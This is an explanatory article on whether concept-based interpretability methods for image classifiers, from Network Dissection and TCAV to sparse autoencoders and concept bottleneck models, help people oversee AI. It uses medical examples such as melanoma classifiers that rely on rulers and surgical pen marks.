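# Does understanding the concepts inside image models make AI oversight safer, and can the research do harm?

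## What are concepts in an image model, and how could they help oversight?

Concept-based interpretability is a field of AI research that describes what happens inside image-recognition networks in terms of properties people can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "wheel". Researchers usually start with a network that already sorts pictures well, then try to work out which properties it responds to and how strongly each one influences its answer. Many of the test cases come from medicine, because a wrong answer there can harm patients.

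Researchers commonly believe that understanding the concepts inside a network helps people oversee AI. Many also believe, and often state in a paper's discussion of its possible benefits and harms, that the research has few immediate negative consequences. This belief raises the question of whether the research is dual-use, meaning that its results can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, a list of the features that sway a medical classifier helps an auditor find its faults, but it would also help someone who wanted to fool the classifier.

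### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "melanoma" (a dangerous skin cancer) and "other". The picture enters as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each with many units, or neurons. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results plus a constant, and in many image networks replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that picture. The activations of one layer form a vector, which is the input to the next layer.

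An algorithm sets the network's weights during training. It compares the network's scores with the correct labels on thousands of pictures and adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error. Ordinary training does not specify which features the network should use.

Simple patterns in an image model's early layers combine into more complicated ones in later layers. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) traced this for the class "tow truck" in VGG16, an image network. Near the input they found oriented patterns and the colour brown. In the middle layers, concepts for wheels and patches of asphalt contributed to a concept something like "wheel on the road". The final layer had one concept for the trucks themselves and another for their usual surroundings (road, trees, people, the car on the hook), and both had a large influence on the network's score for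 "tow truck".

The last step is simple enough to write out. If the final layer has 512 units with activations h₁ to h₅₁₂, the melanoma score is

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b

where each w is a learned weight and b is a constant. The program then takes the exponential of every class score and divides by their sum, which gives probabilities. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one unit responds to rulers. Its activation is 3 when a ruler is in the photograph, and its weight towards melanoma is 0.5, so the ruler adds 1.5 to the melanoma score. For a lesion whose melanoma score would otherwise be 1 below the score for "other", the probability of melanoma goes from 27% to 62%. Nothing about the skin has changed.

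### What a test score leaves out

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on pictures it did not train on. Those pictures often come from the same hospitals and cameras as the training set, so a shortcut that works on the training pictures also works on the test pictures.

*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly et al., 2019) describes a real algorithm that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the image had a ruler in it, because rulers appeared more often with cancer in its data. Surgical pen marks have a similar effect. *Principles, applications, and future of artificial intelligence in dermatology* explains that doctors often make these marks during biopsies, so a mark shows that someone suspected cancer, not that cancer was there. Researchers call a feature a spurious cue if it is correlated with the right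 answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) counted many possible spurious cues in the training images of ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs: 3,445 cases of ruler marks, 9,187 of darkened edges and 621 of ink marks.

An image model can score well for bad reasons. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a synthetic skin dataset and got 100% accuracy, then found that it relied heavily on surgical markings to predict melanoma. They also cite an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which a model reached an AUC of 73% on images with the lesion completely covered. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 50%. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*,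 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

This is partly an argument for better tests. Kelly and colleagues cite a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of medical-imaging algorithms had tested them on data from other institutions. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can also paste that cue into photographs and see how the score changes, without examining the network's internals. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) did this with the black frames that surround some skin images, and the predictions for almost all samples switched from benign to malignant.

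But someone has to suspect the frame first. Concept descriptions would be most useful for identifying features to suspect, though other methods can do this too. Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute for AI research, describes an audit that used a generative model to alter lesion images until a classifier rated them more benign or more malignant, and drew on human expertise to judge the classifier's reasoning. Concept descriptions therefore need to add to what a determined tester can learn from outputs alone, which is a higher standard than being more informative than a test score.

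### Heat maps and concepts

A heat map is a common way to explain a single prediction. It colours each region of the picture by how much that region influenced the model's score. One type works backwards from the score to estimate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

A heat map marks a location in the image, and the viewer has to work out what the model responded to there. That is easy when the bright patch sits on a ruler at the edge of the frame, but the viewer has to guess when the ruler lies against the lesion and the patch covers both. Some cues have no particular location. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) found a unit in a melanoma classifier that responds to red skin. If the whole photograph is reddish, a heat map can't single out any one area.

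A concept here is a property people can recognise and name, such as a colour, a texture, a part of an object or a whole object. Researchers use concepts to describe what a network responds to. A concept description links the property to one unit, such as "this unit responds to measurement scale bars", or to a pattern across many units. Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including ones for which people have no natural description. Their usage is a reminder that a network may rely on something people have no words for.

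Concepts can also describe how a network treats a whole class, whereas a heat map covers one picture at a time. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example explanation for the class "bedroom" that has 37 concepts. A bed adds 4.2 to the explanation's score, a coffee table subtracts 1.5 and a sofa subtracts 1.3. Sky adds 1.3, which is harder to make sense of.

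The two kinds of explanation can be used together. Yan and colleagues, for example, grouped thousands of pictures partly by their heat maps, then had people name what each group had in common.

### The three tasks of oversight

Oversight means people judging an AI system before release, watching it in use, and correcting or stopping it. A description of the model's concepts could help with each task in a different way.

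Before an image model is released, knowing its concepts would let an examiner compare its reasons with medical knowledge. Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time. Dreyer and colleagues checked a classifier's units against concepts from this rule. Some units matched legitimate signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion, but others matched scale bars and blue sticking plasters. Faults of this kind can get through approval. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined a network already approved as a medical device in Europe and found that surgical markings raised its melanoma scores and false alarm rate.

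When the system is in use, the overseer is often a doctor with one patient. Stanford Medicine (2024) describes clinicians who assess the patient themselves and then choose whether to accept the algorithm's suggestion. Clinicians also make mistakes. In a review of 12 studies, practitioners without AI help correctly diagnosed about 75% of people with skin cancer. A note showing that the scale bar contributed heavily to the suggestion would give the doctor a specific reason to discount it. The same information could help whoever maintains the system. If the ruler unit is active far more often at a new clinic than in the training data, they have reason to recheck the scores there.

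Knowing which concepts a model relies on can help a developer decide what to change, whereas a fall in accuracy shows only that something is wrong. If the model relies on rulers, the developer could remove or rebalance the photographs that contain them, edit the network, or tell clinics to keep rulers out of the frame. Yan and colleagues built a system in which a person gives a single instruction, in effect "never focus on rulers", that applies to the entire training set.

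Most of this requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. The developer has this access, and an inspector might. A clinic that buys a finished product generally won't, so it would depend on whatever concept information the developer chose to share.

### Four conditions, and a ruler

Concepts can improve oversight only if four conditions hold: the method finds the concept, the network uses it, an overseer recognises a fault from it, and the overseer is able to act. If each condition held in four cases out of five, given that the ones before it held, all four would hold only 41% of the time. The ruler example shows what can go wrong at each step.

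Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 classifier trained on a public skin-lesion benchmark and found that unit 403 in its second-to-last layer responded to measurement scale bars. However, they had put rulers on their list of concepts to look for because earlier papers had reported the problem. This is decent evidence that the method can find a known problem, and weaker evidence that it would have found an unknown one. The method also flags units that match nothing on the list, so that people can inspect them by hand. It could still miss rulers if the network spreads the concept over many units, or if one unit responds both to rulers and to several unrelated things.

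Finding the unit only establishes that information about rulers is present. If its weights towards the class scores were close to zero, the ruler would barely affect the diagnosis. Dreyer and colleagues therefore measured how much each concept contributed to predictions, and found that the scale bar counted slightly more towards "melanoma" than towards "other". Yan and colleagues studied a different network trained on overlapping data and found that rulers often supported a "benign" prediction instead. Their finding is consistent with earlier work, cited in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, that linked ruler marks with benign lesions. An overseer therefore needs to know how much the ruler matters, and in which direction, for each network separately.

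Someone then has to recognize that this is a fault, and the label alone doesn't quite settle that, even for a ruler, which looks like an obvious case. Dreyer and colleagues treat the ruler as background that should not influence the result, but diameter is part of the ABCDE rule, and a network could in principle use a scale bar to judge a lesion's size. Red skin seems harder still, because a dermatologist would have to decide whether the redness is a symptom or an accident of the photograph. Faults are also easy to miss in a long list, such as a ruler in thirtieth place on a list like the one for "bedroom".

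Deleting the units linked to a fault may not fix it. Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 units in the layer, choosing ones that they had linked to artefacts such as rulers, plasters and red skin. Accuracy on clean images rose a little, but the network remained highly sensitive to the artefacts, perhaps because other units carried the same information. Adding a red tint still cut accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Retraining on pictures with artefacts pasted in at random greatly reduced the sensitivity but required more computation.

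Yan and colleagues had mixed results with their instruction method. They built training sets in which every image of one class contained a particular artefact, then tested on images without that pattern. Telling the network to ignore dark corners raised accuracy from 61% to 83%. Telling it to ignore rulers raised accuracy from 77.9% to 80.4%, but with a spread of more than six points between runs, it is hard to be confident that the instruction helped. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude from work on other kinds of model that identifying a mechanism, and even confirming that it causes a behaviour, does not guarantee reliable control over that behaviour.

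The actions an overseer can take also depend on their role. A developer can retrain the network, and a regulator may be able to withhold approval. The doctor can do neither, but can retake the photograph without the ruler.

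## How are concepts found inside an image model?

Nobody can act on a ruler concept in a melanoma classifier until some method has found it. Researchers can write a list of concepts and look for each one in the network, or look for recurring patterns in the network's activations and name them afterwards. The best-known methods from 2017 start from a list, so they find only the concepts someone thought to include. Much current work starts from the activations, usually with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, and has a language model suggest the names. This suits an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, although someone still has to check the names.

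As complete recipes the older methods are mostly history, but the newer ones reuse their parts.

### Matching units to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for concepts in single units. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark which pixels belong to the labelled item, such as a wheel.

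In most image networks a unit applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so it produces a coarse grid of activations and not just one number. Network Dissection runs every Broden picture through the network and finds the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, marks the region above that level, and compares this region with the labelled region for each concept:

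IoU = (pixels in both regions) ÷ (pixels in at least one of them)

IoU stands for intersection over union. Over the whole collection, the program counts the pixels that are in both the unit's marked regions and the concept's labels, then divides by the number that are in at least one of them. Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 150 pixels, the "wheel" labels cover 200, and 70 pixels are in both. Then 280 pixels are in at least one, and the IoU is 70 ÷ 280 = 0.25.

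Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04, and if several concepts passed, they kept the one with the highest score. Two regions of 100 pixels each would pass with only eight pixels in common. The cut-off is less lenient than this suggests, because a unit's marked region covers only 0.5% of positions. For a concept that fills 5% of the pixels, even a perfectly placed region would score only about 0.1.

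People mostly agreed with the automatic labels for units in late layers. Bau and colleagues took units that people had already found interpretable, showed raters 15 pictures per unit with the regions that activated it most strongly highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people.

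In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are a sensible place to look for concepts. They applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, which replaced each unit with a weighted blend of all of them. The rotation loses no information, and the next layer could undo it and give exactly the same predictions. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so individual units match concepts far more often than arbitrary blends do.

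Units and concepts don't always match one to one. Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and some concepts are spread over several units. The method also depends on which concepts people have outlined in its picture collection. For example, a unit that responded to surgical pen marks would get no useful label unless someone had outlined pen marks.

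### Testing a concept someone has chosen

Outlining pixels is slow. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that needs only a small set of example pictures. The user picks a concept such as "striped", a class such as "zebra" and a layer of the network, then supplies pictures of striped things. Some of the paper's experiments used just 30 pictures from a search engine.

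The program runs the striped pictures and a set of random pictures through the network and records the layer's activation vector for each. It then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart by placing a flat boundary between them. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side.

Next, the program checks whether moving a little way in that direction would raise the class score. For a picture x with activation vector a, the sensitivity is

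S(x) = ∇f(a) · v

where f(a) is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from a, and ∇f(a), the gradient, lists how fast that score rises with each activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Take a layer with only two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. For another photograph with gradient (1, −1) it is −0.2, and the same step lowers the score.

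The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures that have positive sensitivity to a concept. If 86 of 100 zebra photographs have positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.86. The calculation uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so the score doesn't show how much stripes matter in each picture.

A single score can also be meaningless, because any two sets of photographs will produce a vector. The problem is clearest in the last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of activations. The gradient is those same weights for every picture, so every vector, even a nonsensical one, scores either 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

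Suppose the striped pictures give 0.84, 0.88, 0.85 and so on, averaging 0.86. For comparison, the user replaces the striped pictures with a new set of random ones in each run and gets 0.95, 0.10, 0.60 and so on, averaging about 0.5. The stripes have a consistent effect and the random vectors don't.

It also helps to check that the vector stands for the intended concept. To do this, Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by how closely their activations matched the vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which seems to fit the concept. However, a flat boundary can't separate every concept from its opposite. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes two extensions for concepts where it fails.

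With 30 photographs of rulers, TCAV could test whether rulers push a classifier towards "melanoma". It would never bring up rulers by itself.

### Discovering concepts without labels

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that removes the need to choose concepts in advance. ACE takes a trained classifier and about 50 pictures of one class. It cuts each picture up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and groups segments with similar activation vectors. After removing outliers, it treats each group as a concept and ranks the groups by TCAV score. For "police van", the police logo and the tyre ranked high, while the asphalt under the van did not matter.

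The groups looked coherent to people. When 30 participants were shown six segments, one of which didn't belong, they identified it 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less about names. When participants had to describe a group in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. People can evidently see that some segments belong together even when what they share has no obvious name.

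ACE puts each segment in exactly one group, so a segment showing a wheel on wet asphalt has to count as one or the other. Later methods allow mixtures. They collect the activations into a table A, with one row per piece of picture and one column per unit, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one piece of a picture. The user chooses the number of concepts, and an algorithm finds the U and W that rebuild A with the smallest squared error.

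Suppose a layer has three units and W has two rows, (2, 0, 1) for stripes and (0, 3, 1) for grass. If a crop has 1.5 of stripes and 1 of grass, its rebuilt activations are 1.5 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (3, 3, 2.5). If the true activations were (3, 3.2, 2.4), the approximation would be off by 0.2 on the second unit and 0.1 on the third.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) used this approach in a method called ICE, described in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. They required every number in U and W to be zero or more, so ICE represents a picture as a sum of concepts, with none subtracted.

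In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that ACE's clustering fits the same equation, with each row of U restricted to a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They compared clustering with the non-negative method and with principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative amounts. On ResNet50, a common image network, PCA rebuilt the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, versus 0.57 for the non-negative method and 0.66 for clustering. But PCA's concepts changed the most when the researchers drew a different subset of pictures. An auditor would probably accept slightly worse reconstruction in exchange for more consistent concepts.

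ICE works on the network's last grid of activations, where each concept's influence is easy to calculate. If the three units in the example have weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 in the zebra score, stripes in an amount of 1 add 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3 to the score, and the same amount of grass subtracts 0.3. The crop has 1.5 of stripes and 1 of grass, so they contribute 1.95 and −0.3. Zhang and colleagues also fed the rebuilt activations back into the network to measure how much the approximation had lost. With 30 or more concepts per class, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

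In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) made three changes. They factorised the activations of simple rectangular crops, because networks often train on crops, whereas ACE's oddly shaped segments on a blank background can produce artefacts. They selected pictures by the network's prediction rather than the correct label, so the analysis includes the network's mistakes. They also added a way to split up a concept whose crops look like a jumble. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of that concept and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have combined the separate concepts.

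CRAFT then ranks the concepts by varying their amounts and measuring how much of the resulting variation in the class score each one causes, alone or in combination with others. For "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. A person supplied these descriptions, because the program outputs only image crops and numbers.

CRAFT fits its factorisation to the activations alone, so it can rebuild them well but lose a small difference that changes the classifier's answer. A successor, *FACE* (2025), therefore includes the classifier's predictions in the fitting.

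### Linking concepts across layers

CRAFT can find a concept's components in an earlier layer but doesn't measure how much each one contributes. Kowal and colleagues measured these contributions when they traced "tow truck" through VGG16. Their method, the Visual Concept Connectome, takes a set of pictures, a network and a choice of layers, and needs no labelled concepts.

The program works down from the top layer. It divides each picture into regions with similar activations, then divides each region further using the layer below, so the regions get smaller towards the input. It runs these regions through the network and groups them, as ACE does, separately at every layer. The centre of each group is a concept.

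To link "wheel" in one layer to "wheel on the road" in a later one, the program fits a TCAV vector for "wheel". It then checks whether a small step along this vector moves the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the "wheel on the road" group. The result is a diagram with concepts as nodes and contributions as lines. Kowal and colleagues found that stronger paths through the diagram were associated with higher scores for the class, which is some evidence that the lines reflect real contributions. But the method tests only small steps, so it doesn't establish what would happen if the earlier concept were removed entirely.

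### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually run ACE, ICE and CRAFT on one class at a time, but a sparse autoencoder can learn a single dictionary of concepts for all classes. It is a separate, much simpler network that rewrites the image model's activations as a combination of a few dictionary entries. Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models and then applied them to vision models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that in vision models they recover features such as object parts, textures and attributes.

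De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use a standard version. Its encoder turns activations into dictionary entries:

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E)

Its decoder turns the entries back into activations:

â = W_Dᵀh + b_D

Here a is the list of n activations that the image network produces for a picture, and h is a list of m entries, where m is usually larger than n. W_E is a table of encoder weights with n rows and m columns, and b_E is a list of m constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_D is a table of decoder weights with m rows and n columns, and each row is one concept vector. b_D is a baseline of n constants, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The raised ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, and â is the rebuilt version of a.

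Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make this loss small, averaged over the pictures:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The term ‖a − â‖² is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors. The term ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in h, and λ is a positive number that the researcher sets. A larger λ penalizes active entries more, so the autoencoder uses fewer of them.

The penalty is meant to address polysemantic units, which respond to more than one concept. Suppose a layer has only two units but the network needs to represent three concepts. Wheels produce activations of (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and stripes about (0.7, 0.7). The first unit then responds to both wheels and stripes, so any single label for it will be incomplete. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have units by having unrelated concepts share units on a large scale.

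An autoencoder with one entry for each of the three directions could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) from the stripes entry alone, at a penalty of about 1λ, or from the wheel and grass entries together, at 1.4λ. Training favours the stripes entry because its penalty is lower. That choice is probably right if wheels and grass rarely appear together, but it would mislabel a car parked on a lawn as stripes.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues treat the sparse autoencoder as another version of A ≈ UW, with a network computing U and a limit on how many entries can be active. The user supplies unlabelled pictures, a dictionary size and a value for λ, and gets a numbered list of directions and the pictures that most activate each one. Some of these directions are useless, and De Santis and colleagues removed those that were never or rarely active, as long as the original network lost only about 1% of the performance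 that the autoencoder preserved.

A few features can retain a lot of information. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to large medical-imaging models. Their autoencoders reproduced up to 94% of the variation in the activations, and ten features preserved up to 88% of performance on later tasks. The missing 12% could still matter a great deal if it concerns rare cases.

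*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as now the most widely used tool for splitting activations into concepts, but argues that a single direction is often too narrow to represent a concept. It replaces each direction with a small block of directions, so that a concept has a position as well as a strength. In the block for a rabbit's face, different positions correspond to the nose and the eyes. In DINOv3, a recent vision model, most concepts took up two to four dimensions.

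In a test on artificial data, Fel and colleagues' blocks recovered 93–97% of the variation in each underlying factor, against about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The test probably overstates the blocks' advantage, because the researchers generated the data from the kind of structure that blocks assume. The blocks also described real activations from DINOv3 more compactly, which is better evidence. This result suggests that some entries in an ordinary dictionary are fragments of a larger concept, so an auditor who counts or deletes entries one by one could make mistakes.

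### Giving the concepts names

A dictionary with thousands of numbered entries is not much use to an overseer unless the entries are labelled. Labelling them by hand is slow because someone has to look at the top pictures for each entry, so researchers have largely automated the labelling.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) matches units in an image model to words. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions to convert both into vectors so that matching pairs are close together. The user supplies the image model, a set of unlabelled pictures and a list of words. The program uses CLIP to score how well every word fits every picture, and records how strongly a given unit responds to each picture. It then picks the word whose scores best match the unit's responses, giving the most weight to pictures that activate the unit strongly.

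Using the 20,000 most common English words as possible labels, the program labelled every unit in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. In a check of 500 random units, the labels were a good match for 65.5%. The main drawback of this fast method is that it can only choose labels from the list, which leaves out specialist terms such as "dermoscopic scale bar".

Newer methods let a language model propose names freely and then test them. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with a scored list of ten candidate labels for a unit, five of them the best matches from a standard list. A language model reads the scored list and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of that concept, the program runs them through the network under study, and the unit's average activation becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also tries to combine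 the three best candidates into one broader concept. For one unit, the label from the standard list was "pool table", but the method found that the unit responded more strongly to weightlifting.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the labels by measuring how often a generated picture of the named concept activates the unit more than a control picture does. LINE scored 0.93 to 0.97 across six networks, where 0.5 is chance, and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.74 to 0.90. LINE's lead may come partly from the test, since LINE also chooses its labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit. A separate test measured the correlation between a unit's activation and how well each picture fits the label. On that test, an earlier method called DnD beat LINE on both networks trained to recognise places.

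LINE needs only the unit's activations, not the model's weights or gradients, so a developer could let an inspector use it without handing over the whole model. It also keeps every candidate concept with its score. If "strawberry" and "fire engine" both score highly, the inspector can see that the unit may be polysemantic.

A more direct method, used in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), is to feed a blank white image to a vision model that supplies a language model with visual input, artificially switch on one dictionary entry, and ask the language model to describe the image. Because the image is blank, the description should come from that entry.

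### Building concepts into the classifier

All of these methods explain a network that somebody has already trained. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that has to go through named concepts to reach its answer. Koh and colleagues coined the term in 2020, and Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, write the common linear form in two steps:

c = W_C z

y = W_F c + b_F

Here z is the activation vector from an existing network, and W_C turns it into a list c with one score per concept. W_F and the constants b_F then turn the concept scores into the class scores y. Each concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight for that class. The class scores depend on the picture only through the concept scores, so a person can change one concept score and see how the class scores change.

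De Santis and colleagues describe a case in which a skin-lesion model wrongly predicted basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, because it had scored "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" highly. Setting that one score to zero corrected the prediction.

Koh and colleagues trained the concept scores on labels from people, which are expensive to collect. Later researchers had language models write the concept lists, and these included items such as "loud music" that no picture can show. To remove such items, Srivastava and colleagues ran an object detector over the training pictures and dropped every concept it never found. But a language model's list describes what a class generally looks like, and the network may have learned to use something else.

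The 2026 models take their concepts from the network itself. De Santis and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. They show GPT-4.1 ten pictures that activate an entry in the autoencoder and ten that don't, and ask it to name the entry. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 pictures, and the researchers use these labels to train a new concept layer. They don't use the autoencoder's entries directly, because a name is only a guess about what an entry does. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $12 for the 73 concepts in their skin-lesion model and $420 for the 2,648 concepts in a model of everyday objects.

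A bottleneck with enough concepts can score well on accuracy even if the concepts are random words. De Santis and colleagues therefore compared models at a fixed level of brevity, with an average of five concepts making up 95% of the total contribution to a class score. Their skin-lesion model correctly classified 72.8% of pictures, compared with 79.4% for the original network. On everyday objects, the figures were 72.2% and 76.2%. Losing more than six points of accuracy is a serious drawback in a diagnostic tool, and some hospitals might reasonably decide that a readable last step doesn't justify it.

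In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) try to keep the list of concepts short from the start. They train an ordinary classifier as a teacher, then build a bottleneck one concept at a time. In each round, the program takes the pictures where the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's and finds regions that the teacher relies on but the bottleneck doesn't. It then adds the dictionary entry that best accounts for the difference. The concepts are named last, when there may be only a few dozen of them. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, partly because a well-named concept can be a spurious cue. A person can feasibly check a few dozen names, but not thousands.

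*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a language model for part of that judgement. The model gives low scores to concepts that look like shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background, so that the program drops them. This could be sensible when building a new classifier, but it would be a mistake when auditing an existing one, because the ruler would be among the first concepts dropped.

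### Access, labour and claims

The choice of method depends partly on what the developer will share and how much time people have. It should also depend on the claim an overseer wants to make.

| Method | Access to the network | Human labour | Claim a result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (2017) | Activations | Outlining every concept in a picture collection | This unit's strongest responses overlap with this concept |
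| TCAV (2017) | Activations and gradients | Choosing a concept and collecting a few dozen examples | A small step towards the concept raises the class score for this share of pictures |
| ACE, ICE, CRAFT (2019–2022) | Activations, plus the later layers for ranking | Naming groups of crops or segments | This pattern recurs in the class and has this estimated influence |
| Visual Concept Connectome (2024) | Activations and gradients at several layers | Naming groups of segments | A small step towards one concept moves a later layer towards another |
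| Sparse autoencoders (in wide use now) | Activations for many pictures | Choosing settings and checking names | This direction helps to rebuild the activations from a few parts |
| CLIP-Dissect (2022), LINE (2026) | Activations | Checking names | This unit responds strongly to pictures that fit this name |
| Concept bottleneck models (2020 to now) | Activations, plus training data for the new layers | Labelling concepts, or checking automatic names | These concept scores produced the new model's answer |

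## Do the concepts describe what the network actually computes?

An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the network actually computes. The claim that a melanoma classifier has a "ruler" concept could mean that the network's activations contain enough information to tell whether a ruler is in the picture (presence), that the network uses this information to compute its answer (use), or that the ruler belongs to a list of concepts that accounts for everything the network does (completeness). These claims need separate tests, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

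### Presence, use and completeness

Researchers test whether a concept is present in a layer by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise the concept from the layer's activations, then testing the probe on new pictures. A probe may well find stripes even in a network with random weights, because such a network preserves a lot of the picture, so a good score alone doesn't show that the network learned the concept. If a probe scored 90% on the trained network and 85% on a random one, the network's training would account for only five of those percentage points.

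*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to predict emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The same thing can happen when a program compares each of 512 units with 1,000 concepts. If one comparison in 10,000 looks like a match by chance, about 51 matches will be false. Méloux and colleagues report that probes, sparse autoencoders and even tests of cause and effect can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each explanation against a stated alternative and report how uncertain it is.

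The usual test for use is to switch the concept off and measure how much the output changes. For a single unit this means setting its activation to zero. In the made-up ruler example from earlier, that would lower the probability of melanoma from 62% back to 27%. For a concept vector v of length 1, the program removes the part of the activations that lies along v:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

effect = f(a) − f(a′)

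For a layer of two units with a = (3, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and class weights of 1 and −0.5, the amount of the concept is a · v = 2.6. Removing the concept leaves a′ = (1.44, −1.08) and lowers the class score from 2.5 to 1.98, so the effect is 0.52.

But the second activation is now negative, which can't happen in a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. The rest of the network has never received such an input, which could account for part of the effect. A common remedy is to set the concept to its average amount over ordinary pictures. If the average is 2, the activations become (2.64, 0.52), which look normal, and the effect shrinks to 0.12. The two numbers measure different things, so a report that a concept "matters" should state what the researchers replaced it with.

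Testing a concept by switching it off can also miss a real effect. Suppose two units both respond to rulers and the next layer uses whichever activation is larger. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, but switching off both can change the diagnosis.

A more informative test also changes the image itself. Suppose pasting a ruler into photographs raises the melanoma score by 1.5 on average, but by only 0.3 when the examiner holds the ruler concept at its usual level. Then about 80% of the ruler's effect passes through the concept, and the other 20% passes through a route the examiner hasn't found.

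Many published labels for units have not been tested in this way. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) distinguishes explanations of what activates a neuron from explanations of how the neuron affects the model's output, and notes that evaluating the second type rigorously will need different methods. Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and LINE all produce explanations of the first type.

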